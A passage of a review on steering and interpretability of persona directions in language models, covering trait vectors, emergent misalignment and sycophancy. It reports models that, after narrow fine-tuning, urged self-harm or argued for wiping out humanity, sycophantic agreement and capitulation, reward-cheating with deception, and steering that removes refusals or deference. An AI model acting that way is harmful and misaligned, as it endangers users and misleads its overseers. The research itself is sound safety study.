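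They also replayed several conversations that had gone wrong. In one, a simulated user in distress became increasingly attached to Llama, which eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, Llama encouraged the user earlier in the conversation to connect with other people, and it treated the same message as a sign of serious distress. These are a few selected examples, but they show that capping can also affect conversations that aren't deliberate jailbreaks.

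The Assistant Axis also misses some changes of character that matter for safety. For example, the compliant-persona direction that blocks refusal is nearly perpendicular to it. Finding the axis does not identify the components behind it. *Many Are My Names* (2026) investigates those components with sparse autoencoders.

### How the choice of roles affects the first component

PCA finds the largest differences in a sample, so the first component can change with the choice of roles even when the model stays the same. Suppose roles differ in only two independent ways, how theatrical they are and how large a social group they represent. If the variances are 9 and 4, theatricality is the first component and explains 69% of the variation. In a sample of sober officials and citizens, the variances might be 1 and 4. Group size would then be the first component and explain 80%.

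*The Granularity Axis* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses 75 roles at five levels of social scale, from a worried parent to the president of the World Bank, and the same 240 questions as Lu and colleagues. In Qwen3 8B, the first principal component explained 53% of the variation and had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the difference between large-scale and small-scale roles. The result in Llama 3.1 8B was similar. The social-scale direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.23 with the Assistant Axis in Qwen and 0.35 in Llama, and the default assistant fell around the third or fourth level instead of at one end.

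So closeness to the assistant may not always be the main way characters differ. The collective-to-individual component that came second in the larger Qwen and Llama models somewhat resembles social scale. The two studies may have found related directions in a different order because they sampled different roles.

Qin and colleagues also measured how many components share the variation, using the participation ratio:

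PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Here λᵢ is the variance along component i. If k components have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is k. The ratio was 3.4 in Qwen3 8B and 4.4 in Qwen3 32B, and 5.0 in Llama 3.1 8B and 8.6 in Llama 3.1 70B. Even roles chosen to differ along one scale therefore spread over several dimensions, and over more of them in the larger models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that fine-tuning a Qwen3 model on insecure code reduced the number of dimensions.

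The social-scale direction influences behaviour, but unevenly. On 12 prompts that allowed local answers, adding it raised the average scale of Llama's responses from 2.0 to 3.2 out of 5. Subtracting it on more general policy questions made the answers more local, but 42.5% of them degenerated.

### Trait vectors

Researchers can also compute a difference in means for a single trait rather than a whole character, and they call the result a trait vector or persona vector. They usually instruct the model to be sarcastic, for example, in one system prompt and not to be sarcastic in another. They then keep the responses that a judge model rates as good examples.

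Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, applied this method to 53 traits in Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. A judge scored responses for each trait from 0 to 100, before and after the researchers added the vector. They then sorted the traits into three groups:

- natural traits scored at least 70 without steering and gained at most 10 points from it;
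- steerable traits scored below 70 without steering and gained at least 10 points;
- intractable traits scored below 70 and gained little, or the model would not produce the examples needed to compute a vector.

| Kind of trait | Qwen3 8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician's manner (17 traits) | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
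| General style and personality (19) | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 5 |
| Primary-school teaching (8) | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Work as an agent (9) | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |
| Total (53) | 28 / 24 / 1 | 18 / 29 / 6 |

Steering most strongly affected traits that a good assistant normally lacks, such as exaggeration, rudeness and hallucination. All nine agentic traits, including resourcefulness and curiosity, were natural in both models.

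A natural trait may still have a direction that controls it. If a model already scores 92 for curiosity, steering can add at most 8 points, so the trait counts as natural no matter how effective the vector is. Subtracting the vector would be more informative, but Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not do this systematically or compare their vectors with random ones. Their judge, gpt-oss-20b, was also one of the two models they studied. The groups therefore describe how outputs respond to one kind of intervention, and give little evidence about how the models represent the traits.

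A trait can also be labelled "intractable" because the method failed, rather than because of a property of the model. The original gpt-oss-20b would not produce positive examples of *evil*, so the researchers computed a vector from a fine-tuned version with weaker safeguards. Adding it to the original model raised the average score for *evil* to as much as 62, though responses varied widely. In some of the remaining refusals, the model started towards a harmful answer in its chain of thought, then switched to refusing.

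### Combining traits

Adding the steering vectors for two traits often weakens at least one of the traits, which suggests that their directions are not independent. Zeng and colleagues tested all 171 pairs of the 19 general traits in Qwen3 8B, adding both vectors at full strength at the same layer. In 64 pairs, both traits remained strong. In 67, one trait stayed strong while the other lost more than 20 points compared with steering for it alone. In the remaining 40, both lost more than 20 points.

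All 40 of these failures involved two steerable traits. When one trait was steerable and the other natural, the model sometimes lost one but never both, probably because it shows a natural trait even without the added vector.

Overlapping directions could produce all three outcomes. If a and b are trait vectors of lengths ‖a‖ and ‖b‖, adding both changes the projection along a by

‖a‖ + ‖b‖ cos(a, b)

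Suppose the vectors for two traits, a and b, are added together, and each has length 5 and their cosine similarity is −0.6. The projection onto each trait's direction rises by 5 − 3 = 2 instead of 5, so both traits may fail to appear. If a has length 10 instead, its projection rises by 7 while that of b falls by 1, and a dominates. If the vectors are perpendicular, neither changes the other's projection. Adding two full-strength vectors can also fail because the combined change to the activations is too large, so a failed combination does not prove that the traits conflict.

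Vectors with different names can also control much the same behaviour. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) tests vectors for five traits in an agent. All five mainly made the model act more on its own and defer less to the user. The vector for persistence raised the measure of autonomy by 1.29 standard deviations, but the measure of persistence by only 0.52.

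The vectors still affected how the model acted. Without steering, 78% of its tool calls were questions to the user. With the autonomy vector, 48% ran code, and with the tool-use vector, 88% were web searches. A shared disposition to act explains much of the effect, but a one-dimensional description would miss these differences.

### Personality and emotion

Larger collections of traits also show a few dominant dimensions. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, used 385 pairs of opposites, such as warm and cold. For each pair, they had Qwen2.5 7B write responses in the style of fictional characters known for either extreme, then subtracted the average activations for one extreme from those for the other. They compared the resulting directions with volunteers' ratings of about 2,000 fictional characters.

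The researchers measured how similar each pair of traits was, both in the model's activations and in human ratings. The two sets of similarities had a correlation of 0.77, or 0.71 with pairs of near-synonyms removed. The model could have relied on knowing the characters, so the researchers also tried prompts that did not name any. On the same 220 traits, the correlation was 0.64 without names and 0.78 with them.

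The first principal component explained 37% of the variation and mostly concerned competence, with pairs such as knowledgeable versus ignorant. The second explained 22% and mostly concerned warmth. In 1968, psychologists found two similar dimensions in people's judgements of trait words. The remaining 41% of the variation lay outside these two components. Geng and colleagues did not test whether either component controls behaviour.

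Emotion representations show a similar pattern. Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues studied 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the representational part of their work in the base version of Gemma 2 27B, using 205,200 short stories that Claude wrote, each to portray one emotion. The first component tracked valence, or how pleasant an emotion is. It explained 26.7% of the variation in Gemma, compared with about 27% in Claude, and its correlation with human ratings was 0.72.

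The second component explained 13.4% of the variance and seemed to represent arousal, the difference between calm and agitated emotions. This result was less stable. Hollowell found it only in later layers and only when running PCA on all 171 emotions, not on the 45 that had human ratings. A third component explained 11.6%, nearly as much as the second. When two components explain almost the same variance, they can be rotated within their shared plane with very little loss, so small changes in the data can mix them. The plane may therefore be stable even if the two axes within it are not.

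The base model had no assistant training, so that training cannot have created this structure. Some of it was present before the first layer. The correlation with human valence ratings was already 0.48 in the vectors the model looks up for individual tokens.

### When a few dimensions describe a behaviour better than one

We can't tell how many directions control a behaviour from the share of variance that a component explains. Variance measures how much a set of examples differs along a direction, while control depends on how much the output changes when an experimenter moves the activation along it. A direction can have a large effect on the output despite having little variance, or no effect despite having a lot.

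A more useful test is to compare cases with the same projection and check whether the behaviour still differs in a way that matters. One direction is reasonably good at showing whether a model is in its usual assistant character, but it doesn't show whether a new character is dangerous, as the angel and demon illustrate. The number of dimensions needed therefore depends partly on how specific the question is.

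Controlling one aspect of a character also takes far fewer dimensions than describing the whole character. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) measures how much of the average shift in activations caused by persona prompts is captured by three directions for different aspects of empathy. These directions account for only 2.6% to 3.1% of the squared size of the shifts, though that is more than 30 times what three random directions would capture.

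Using several directions instead of one improves control over some personas but not others. In *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, Malik and ElSherief (2026) trained a classifier to detect a persona and removed its direction from the activations, repeating this until no linear classifier could detect the persona. They then strengthened or weakened the activations within the subspace formed by the removed directions. In Llama 3 8B, this changed emoji use much more than adding or subtracting a single difference-in-means direction. But the difference in means was better at suppressing three of the six personas, including refusal, which it reduced by 21.6%, compared with 4.3% for the subspace.

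This comparison changes both the number of directions and the operation applied to them. The subspace method multiplies whatever persona signal is already present, while the other method adds a fixed amount. Malik and ElSherief attribute their method's advantage to this difference in operation, so the comparison is not clear evidence that personas need several directions. A fairer test would compare multiplying the component along one direction with multiplying the components along several.

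Some changes of character may not follow a straight line. *PersonaManifold* (2026) describes steering a model from a conflict-averse paediatrician to a confrontational trial lawyer. Partway along the straight line between them, the model both welcomed a colleague's criticism and challenged it. This pair was one of the most strongly curved in the study, and mixing opposite characters may naturally produce a contradictory answer. Still, if intermediate characters usually lie along a curve, a few directions can identify the region that contains them but not the path through it.

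## Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

Training can also change a model's character, sometimes unintentionally. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained security flaws that the text never mentioned. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it told users to electrocute themselves, proposed violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) puts the rate at about 20% of answers for GPT-4o and 4.7% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model.

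The training data contained no examples of most of this behaviour, but a shift along one existing direction would explain how the model learned it. Suppose that moving the activations one unit along a direction u makes insecure code more likely by 1 point on some scale and dangerous medical advice more likely by 0.6 points. If training on insecure code moves the activations 5 units along u, dangerous medical advice rises by 3 points, even with no medical examples in the training data.

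### A toxic persona latent in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such a direction. They first showed that the effect extends beyond code by fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in one domain at a time, such as health, law or car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers made the model misbehave on 44 unrelated test prompts, while correct answers to the same questions did not. The results were much the same for a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so the effect is not just a loss of refusal training.

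To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text. They then ran the test prompts through the original model and nine misaligned versions, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000, and kept the ten that caused the most misbehaviour while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent.

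In pretraining text, the most effective of the ten latents was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chat data, it was strongly active on jailbreaks in which the user asks the model to adopt a persona. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned versions.

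These results meet the first two conditions for mediation, but the other nine latents also worked in both directions, and they did not all affect the same behaviour. The toxic persona latent increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while a latent for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors. The kind of misbehaviour also varied with the training data. Models trained on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control, while models trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. Domingues and colleagues later scored eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, in eight open-weight models and with 13 training sets, and found that models with nearly the same score on the usual test could differ greatly in what they did wrong.

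Wang and colleagues also used the toxic persona latent to predict misalignment. The increase in its activation after fine-tuning distinguished all the misaligned models in their comparison from the aligned ones. When they mixed correct and incorrect training data, broad misbehaviour appeared once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code was bad, but the latent became more active at only 5%. They propose using it as an early warning. However, the models trained on 5% bad data passed the main misalignment test, so the increase may reflect the bad data rather than a coming change in behaviour. A model trained to cheat on real coding tasks supports the proposal better, because it also passed that test but had a more active latent and showed more deception on other tests.

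A small amount of further training reversed much of the misbehaviour. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, already trained on insecure code, on secure code, and after 35 steps of four examples each only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Using correct health advice instead left 0.5% misaligned. But on a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had still not returned to their original level after 180 steps. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found almost immediate recovery at first, but much of this came from a difference in response length between the harmful and the harmless data. Nobody has shown whether length affected the GPT-4o result.

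### Why the general lesson is easier to learn

A toxic persona explains how bad behaviour could spread from code to other subjects, but not why training fails to stop at the code. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, compared the broad solution with a narrow one. Ordinary fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data gave them broad misalignment. To obtain a model that was harmful only within the training domain, they added a penalty for changing its outputs elsewhere:

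loss = −log P(harmful answers in the domain) + λ · KL(original outputs, new outputs) on other prompts

Here λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty worked, and the narrow solution also had a linear representation. So models can learn the narrow lesson, but they normally learn the general one. Soligo and colleagues compared the two by their efficiency and stability:

- Efficiency measures how low the training loss falls for a change of a given size.
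- Stability measures how little the loss rises when something disturbs the solution.

The general solution was both more efficient and more stable. Efficiency matters because gradient descent moves in proportion to the slope of the loss. If a small step along the general direction lowers the loss by 0.5 and an equal step along a perpendicular narrow direction lowers it by 0.2, the model initially moves 2.5 times as far along the general direction. Once the loss is low, little gradient remains to move the model towards the narrow solution. Stability matters because training is noisy. If a disturbance raises the loss of one solution from 1.0 to 1.1 and that of another from 1.0 to 1.4, training is more likely to settle on the first.

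The general direction also had more influence on the model's predictions for pretraining text, which suggests that it represents something the model already used before fine-tuning.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested whether ordinary training could find a narrow solution if the learning-rate schedule changed. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B on risky financial advice with several schedules, including some that repeatedly raise and lower the rate. No schedule gave clearly better behaviour outside finance at a similar or lower training loss. This agrees with Soligo and colleagues, but it covers only one model and one dataset, and changing the schedule is a weak way to search for a different solution.

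A model does not always learn the general solution first. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, and the models mastered the training task before they began to misbehave elsewhere. In most cases, stopping training early avoided the misbehaviour and kept over 90% of the performance on the task. The broad shift may therefore be an easy way to reduce the loss further once a model can already do the task.

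### Moving the direction into another model

Drake and Eberstadt tested whether a misalignment direction works outside the model that produced it. They fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 32B on insecure code and computed the direction as the difference in mean activations between misaligned and aligned answers. They added it to a model that shared only its pretraining with the source. In one test, they took the direction from a fine-tuned chat model and added it to the original base model. The base model had not been trained on the insecure code, so that training could not have prepared it to respond to the direction.

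Across three training runs, an average of 2.83% of the recipients' answers were coherent and misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions of the same length. That is about 28 answers per 1,000 instead of 11, so only about 17 are due to the direction itself. The average excludes a fourth run because its source model gave too few misaligned answers to estimate a direction.

The rate is low, but it was also low in the source models. After the same fine-tuning, chat models gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time and base models 1.8%. A direction taken from such models could hardly have produced rates like GPT-4o's. The control matters more on questions not used to find the direction. On 20 of these, the base model gave misaligned answers 6.3% of the time with the direction, 3.4% with a random one and 3.8% without steering. More than half of the misaligned answers given with the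 direction would have occurred without it.

A direction other than the transplanted one can also produce misaligned answers. Drake and Eberstadt built a trait vector from instructions to behave badly or well, without any data from emergent misalignment. This vector raised the share of misaligned answers in the ordinary chat model to 11.5%, at a strength where the transplanted direction produced none in 800 answers. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.35 to 0.55.

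In a model that had learned from bad medical advice, removing the model's own misalignment direction reduced misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, so that direction accounted for only about half of the effect. Removing a random direction, the direction from insecure code or the trait vector did not reduce misaligned answers. A vector that can cause broad misbehaviour therefore need not be the one behind a particular model's misbehaviour.

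### Low-rank and full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves each original weight matrix W alone and learns a restricted change to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 5,120 rows and columns, full fine-tuning can adjust 26.2 million numbers. With a rank of 32, B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, so together they contain only 327,680 numbers. Many developers use LoRA for large models because it takes much less memory.

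Drake and Eberstadt compared both methods on the chat version of Qwen2.5 32B. The table shows the share of answers that were coherent and misaligned.

| Training data | LoRA, rank 32 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code (four runs) | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| Bad medical advice (one run) | 25.1% | 22.1% |
| Good medical advice (one run) | 0.3% | 1.0% |

Their explanation is that LoRA, unlike full fine-tuning, has too little freedom to build a separate mechanism for writing insecure code, so LoRA training pushes the model along a misalignment direction that already exists. Bad medical advice may be so close to general misbehaviour that learning it has broad effects with either method.

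The first part of this explanation has some support. Misaligned answers fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64. But the higher-rank adapters also reached a lower training loss, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of rank. The researchers then measured how fast the loss changes as activations move along the misalignment direction. Before training, the slope was −0.52 on insecure code and about zero for a random direction. After full fine-tuning it was −0.004, so moving along the misalignment direction barely reduced the loss. But the slope on *secure* code was −0.37 before training, so most of the initial slope on insecure code had little to do with security flaws.

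The second part, about closeness, is more speculative. Drake and Eberstadt acknowledge that their direct measure of distance barely separates medical advice from code. The contrast between methods may also be specific to this model, since LoRA had no comparable effect in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* describes its training of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code as full fine-tuning, and both models became broadly misaligned.

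### One direction, several directions or overlapping features

Soligo and colleagues found that models trained on different harmful datasets converge on the same direction. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* reports a related convergence in the weights. The weight changes from different narrow tasks had high cosine similarities and lay in shared low-dimensional subspaces. Models made by blending the weights of two such fine-tuned models were still harmful. If the tasks had led to unrelated solutions, blending would probably have removed much of the behaviour. These results are evidence for a shared region, which may have more than one dimension.

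The convergence seems to depend on the format of the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77 in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, while the similarity between medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. In Qwen2.5 32B, when the medical advice was rewritten as code with the same content, the resulting direction had a similarity of only 0.46 to the direction from the original advice.

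The difference also affected steering. Ablating the OLMo medical model's own direction lowered its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but ablating the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%. Li and colleagues take this as evidence against a general misalignment direction. Part of the increase could come from the method, since ablation sets the projection onto the direction to zero, which may not be its normal value in that model.

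Drake and Eberstadt found even less overlap after whitening, which rescales activation space so that ordinary activations vary equally in every direction. The directions from code, medical, financial and sports data then had similarities of only 0.03 to 0.27 with one another. Directions from repeated training runs on code had similarities of 0.75 to 0.84, so random variation between runs cannot explain the low values. Whitening reduced the similarity between the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04. High similarities in other studies may therefore partly reflect a few directions along which all activations vary a lot. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that the misalignment persona is a partly shared subspace.

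Narrow training might cause broad misbehaviour through overlapping features, without any persona. If the direction for insecure code overlaps with one for general harm, strengthening the first also raises the projection on the second. Drake and Eberstadt report that Gouki Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found that this kind of closeness between features predicts whether emergent misalignment appears.

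A prompt's activation before the harmful fine-tuning also helps predict how harmful the model's answer will be afterwards. Li and colleagues took 822 chat prompts and measured how far each one's activation lay from that of the average training prompt before fine-tuning. Prompts closer to the training data produced more harmful answers afterwards, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and dataset. For answers given before fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07. The −0.73 overstates how predictable individual prompts are, because the researchers averaged groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer. Zhang and colleagues predicted scores for single prompts from earlier activations and explained 20% to 50% of the variance.

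Li and colleagues argue that the role of distance rules out a general evil persona. When they told models to be evil, distance had no consistent relation to harm, with correlations from −0.66 to +0.69 in four models. This evidence rules out a persona that training activates equally on all prompts. But training could strengthen a persona most on prompts that resemble the training data, which would produce the same pattern.

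### Damage to the whole set of personas

Narrow training may also make a model worse at playing characters in general. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* tested this by asking four large models 30 questions about moral values. Each model answered as 100 people, ten times per question, before and after training on insecure or secure code.

After training on insecure code, the models' answers became more extreme. GPT-4o chose an end of the scale 19% of the time before training, 73% after insecure code and 48% after secure code. The same character's answers to the same question also became less consistent. A measure of this consistency fell by 75% on average across the models, but it also fell by 60% after secure code, so fine-tuning itself caused most of the inconsistency. The models' general knowledge did not detectably decline.

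When the original models played toxic characters, they rated care and fairness low. Most of the models trained on insecure code rated nearly every moral value high, including those two, so their answers do not fit well with a simple switch to playing a villain.

The study also recorded activations for 1,000 characters in Qwen3 235B and computed the participation ratio, which measures how many dimensions the variation between characters is spread across. Shifting every character's activations by the same vector doesn't change the ratio, because the differences between characters stay the same. After training on insecure code, the ratio in the last layer was 10.5% lower than in the original model. About 7 percentage points of this drop were specific to insecure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the drop specific to insecure code was only half a percentage point.

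This is evidence that training did more than move the characters along one axis in the last layers. A uniform shift in the middle of the network could still be the cause, because later layers process activations nonlinearly and could shrink the differences between characters as a result. The result also comes from one training run per condition.

### Where broad directions come from

Most of this evidence fits a two-part explanation. Pretraining gives a model broad representations of character, because the next word of a villain's speech is easier to predict if the model keeps track of who is speaking. Fine-tuning then strengthens whichever existing representation most easily lowers the loss.

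The first part has good support. The toxic persona latent comes from an autoencoder trained on pretraining text, where it activates on such characters. In the base version of Qwen2.5 32B, Drake and Eberstadt could read the misalignment direction with an AUROC of about 0.89, and adding it changed the model's behaviour. Pretraining text now includes writing by AI assistants, so these results show only that the direction existed before post-training. The same seems to hold for refusal in some base models and for the helpful human characters behind the Assistant Axis.

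Two of Drake and Eberstadt's interventions support the second part. In the first, they told the model during training that the insecure code was for a legitimate security exercise, so the code no longer implied a malicious author. Misaligned answers in the chat model fell from 4.75% to zero. The insecure share of its coherent code also fell, from about 28% to 10%, so some of the improvement may come from weaker learning. In the second, they ablated the misalignment direction throughout LoRA training and restored it for the test. Of the model's coherent prose answers, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they ablated a random direction.

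Blocking a direction during training can also increase the behaviour it was meant to prevent. When the researchers subtracted the misalignment direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-parameter model and from 24% to 50% in the 7-billion-parameter model. Subtracting random directions did not cause this rise. Training probably compensated for the subtraction by pushing the model further along the direction, and the excess remained once the subtraction stopped. Adding the direction during full fine-tuning on insecure code, however, did not produce broad misbehaviour.

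## Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy. Like emergent misalignment, it covers several behaviours, which may or may not share a direction. Most experiments look at one of three:

- In sycophantic agreement, a model endorses a false claim or a debatable opinion because the user holds it.
- In capitulation, a model gives a correct answer and then drops it when the user objects.
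- In flattery, a model praises users or their work more than they deserve.

*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent definition in the research literature. According to *Sycophancy as Material Failure under Pushback Loading* (2026), 94.3% of the experts in that paper's survey called sycophancy a problem, but the experts agreed poorly about which concrete cases count. *Pander Score* (2026) offers a usable definition for factual claims, under which a model is sycophantic if its support for a claim shifts with the user's apparent view by more than any new evidence from the user justifies. A model that changes its answer because the user points out a real mistake is not sycophantic under this definition.

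*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) presents a scale for rating models' responses, with three facets (uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement) and one underlying factor. Because that factor is a pattern in ratings of text, a model could still produce the three behaviours through different internal activity.

### Separate directions for agreement and praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, looked for that internal activity. They built nine datasets from arithmetic problems and simple factual statements. In a typical prompt, the user believes that 18 − 12 is 5 and asks what the model thinks. The user's belief can be true or false and the reply can agree or disagree, which gives four combinations:

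| | Reply is correct | Reply is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reply agrees with the user | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic agreement |
| Reply disagrees with the user | Correct disagreement | Incorrect disagreement |

The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly in at least 80% of 50 samples when the user stated no belief, because a model that doesn't know the answer might agree with the user out of ignorance. They also added praise to some replies, such as calling the user brilliant. The prompts introduced the user as a mathematics professor, so praise for a simple subtraction was clearly excessive. As controls, they used replies with neutral remarks, such as "a passable question".

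The researchers found a direction for each behaviour by taking the difference in mean activations, at the end of the reply, between the examples that showed it and all the others. In Qwen3 30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then partly recovered from layer 30 onwards. The praise direction's similarity to each of the other two stayed below 0.2 at every layer. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

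Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the model represents the two kinds of agreement separately. But one general agreement direction and one truth direction would produce the same pattern. Suppose that agreeing and disagreeing replies lie at +A and −A along the first, and correct and wrong replies at +T and −T along the second. If the four combinations are equally common, the direction for sycophantic agreement is proportional to (A, −T) and the one for genuine agreement to (A, T). Their cosine similarity is

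(A² − T²) / (A² + T²)

The model's early layers may encode that the reply repeats the user's number, but not yet whether the number is right. In those layers, T is close to zero and the similarity is close to 1. When T reaches about 0.93 times A, the similarity is 0.07. On this account there are two dimensions, but neither is specific to sycophancy.

### How selectively the three directions steer

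The researchers then added or subtracted each vector at one layer at a time. The table shows the change in the intended behaviour and the largest change in either of the other two, both averaged over layers. The last column gives the share of layers where steering was selective, meaning it changed the intended behaviour by at least 3 percentage points and at least three times as much as either of the other two.

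| Model | Vector | Intended change (points) | Largest side effect (points) | Selective layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 | 54% |
| | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 | 31% |
| | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 | 35% |
| Qwen3 4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 | 25% |
| | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 | 17% |
| | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 | 41% |
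| | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 | 28% |
| | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 | 63% |

These results are good evidence that praise is separate from agreement. They are much weaker evidence that the two kinds of agreement are separate from each other, because the filtered models already agreed with nearly every true claim and almost no false ones. The researchers therefore added the sycophantic-agreement vector and subtracted the genuine-agreement one. A single agreement direction would pass both tests. Adding it would mainly raise agreement with false claims, since agreement with true ones had little room to rise, and subtracting it would mainly lower agreement with true claims, since agreement with false ones had little room to fall.

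A test on questions about common misconceptions avoids much of this problem. Without steering, 49.8% of Qwen3 30B's answers agreed with a false claim and 6.2% agreed with a true one. Subtracting the sycophantic-agreement vector lowered agreement with false claims by 4.5 percentage points and with true claims by 0.2. Adding the genuine-agreement vector raised them by 0.9 and 2.9 points, respectively. A single direction can't explain these different effects. The effects are small, though, and the test used a steering multiplier of 32, compared with 4 in the main experiment.

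They also tested conversations in which the user keeps pressing a false assumption. On average, the model gave in 0.26 turns earlier with the sycophantic-agreement vector and 0.02 turns earlier with the genuine-agreement vector. But the two vectors hardly differed in their effect on the number of times the model changed its position, which rose by 0.14 with the first and 0.10 with the second.

### Testing both sides of a question

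*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, June 2026) directly tested whether a sycophancy vector also suppresses justified agreement in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. It presented each of 25 topics twice, with the user taking opposite sides. The topics included some with no correct side, such as whether cats are better than dogs, and some with one, such as whether the Earth is round.

Asking about both sides of a topic helps distinguish sycophancy from a stable preference. The model agreed 90% of the time when the user said books are better than films, but it usually disagreed when the user preferred films, so it was expressing a stable preference. It agreed with both sides on seven topics, nearly all of them matters of taste, at an average rate of 93%.

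Buchan computed a vector by subtracting the average activation before agreeing replies from the average before disagreeing ones, and added it at layer 8. Agreement on the sycophantic topics fell by 89%. Agreement with correct factual statements, which had started at a similar level, fell by 14%. The vector therefore captures agreement in general, but affects some kinds far more than others. In a smaller test, random directions produced a gap of 7 percentage points between the two kinds of statement, compared with 75 for the real vector.

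Testing only false claims would have missed the damage. The model already agreed with fewer than 6% of the clearly false statements, so a vector that made it reject every statement could hardly have changed that figure. Suppose a more sycophantic model agrees with 40% of false claims and 96% of true ones, and steering cancels half of all agreement. The rates fall to 20% and 48%, but someone who tested only the false claims would report that steering had halved sycophancy.

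The sycophancy depended on the prompt. In the main experiment, Buchan told the model that it was a friend having a casual conversation and should give its genuine opinion. Without this framing, agreement on the same sycophantic topics fell from 93% to 5%, and when Buchan told the model to answer as an expert, it fell to 2%. Steering with the vector from the casual prompts lowered agreement with correct facts from 100% to 70% under the neutral framing, but by only 3% under the casual framing.

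Buchan suggests that the casual context protects factual agreement, but this is less certain than the other results. In a separate test of steering strengths, the model agreed with only 78% of correct facts in the casual context at the same strength, so the size of the protective effect probably depends on which facts are tested.

Buchan also found that activations before sycophantic and factual agreement varied within largely different subspaces, but that the steering vector projected about equally onto both. So the model may distinguish the two kinds of agreement even though this vector can't target one without the other. The subspaces could also differ because the examples covered different topics, since the sycophantic ones were mostly about pets, drinks and seasons and the factual ones about science and history.

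### No usable direction for capitulation

Models may give up a correct answer after an objection for different reasons than they agree with a user at once. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, studied how Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B respond to objections. The models answered trivia questions, then received one of four objections, such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that the answer had upset the user. Qwen replaced 41.8% of its correct answers with wrong ones, and Llama replaced 43.1%. They corrected only 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong answers, respectively.

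The most effective objection differed between the models. Qwen gave in more often to bare doubt than to an emotional appeal, and Llama did the reverse.

To look for a direction, the researchers recorded activations immediately before the second answer. They compared cases in which a model gave in with cases in which it kept its answer *to the same question*, so that the topic could not account for the difference. They then took the resulting direction through four steps:

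1. They held out all the cases from one question, computed the direction from the other questions, and scored the held-out cases. Holding out single cases would have left near-duplicates in the training data.
2. They shuffled the labels within each question 20 times and repeated the procedure, to see what score meaningless labels produce.
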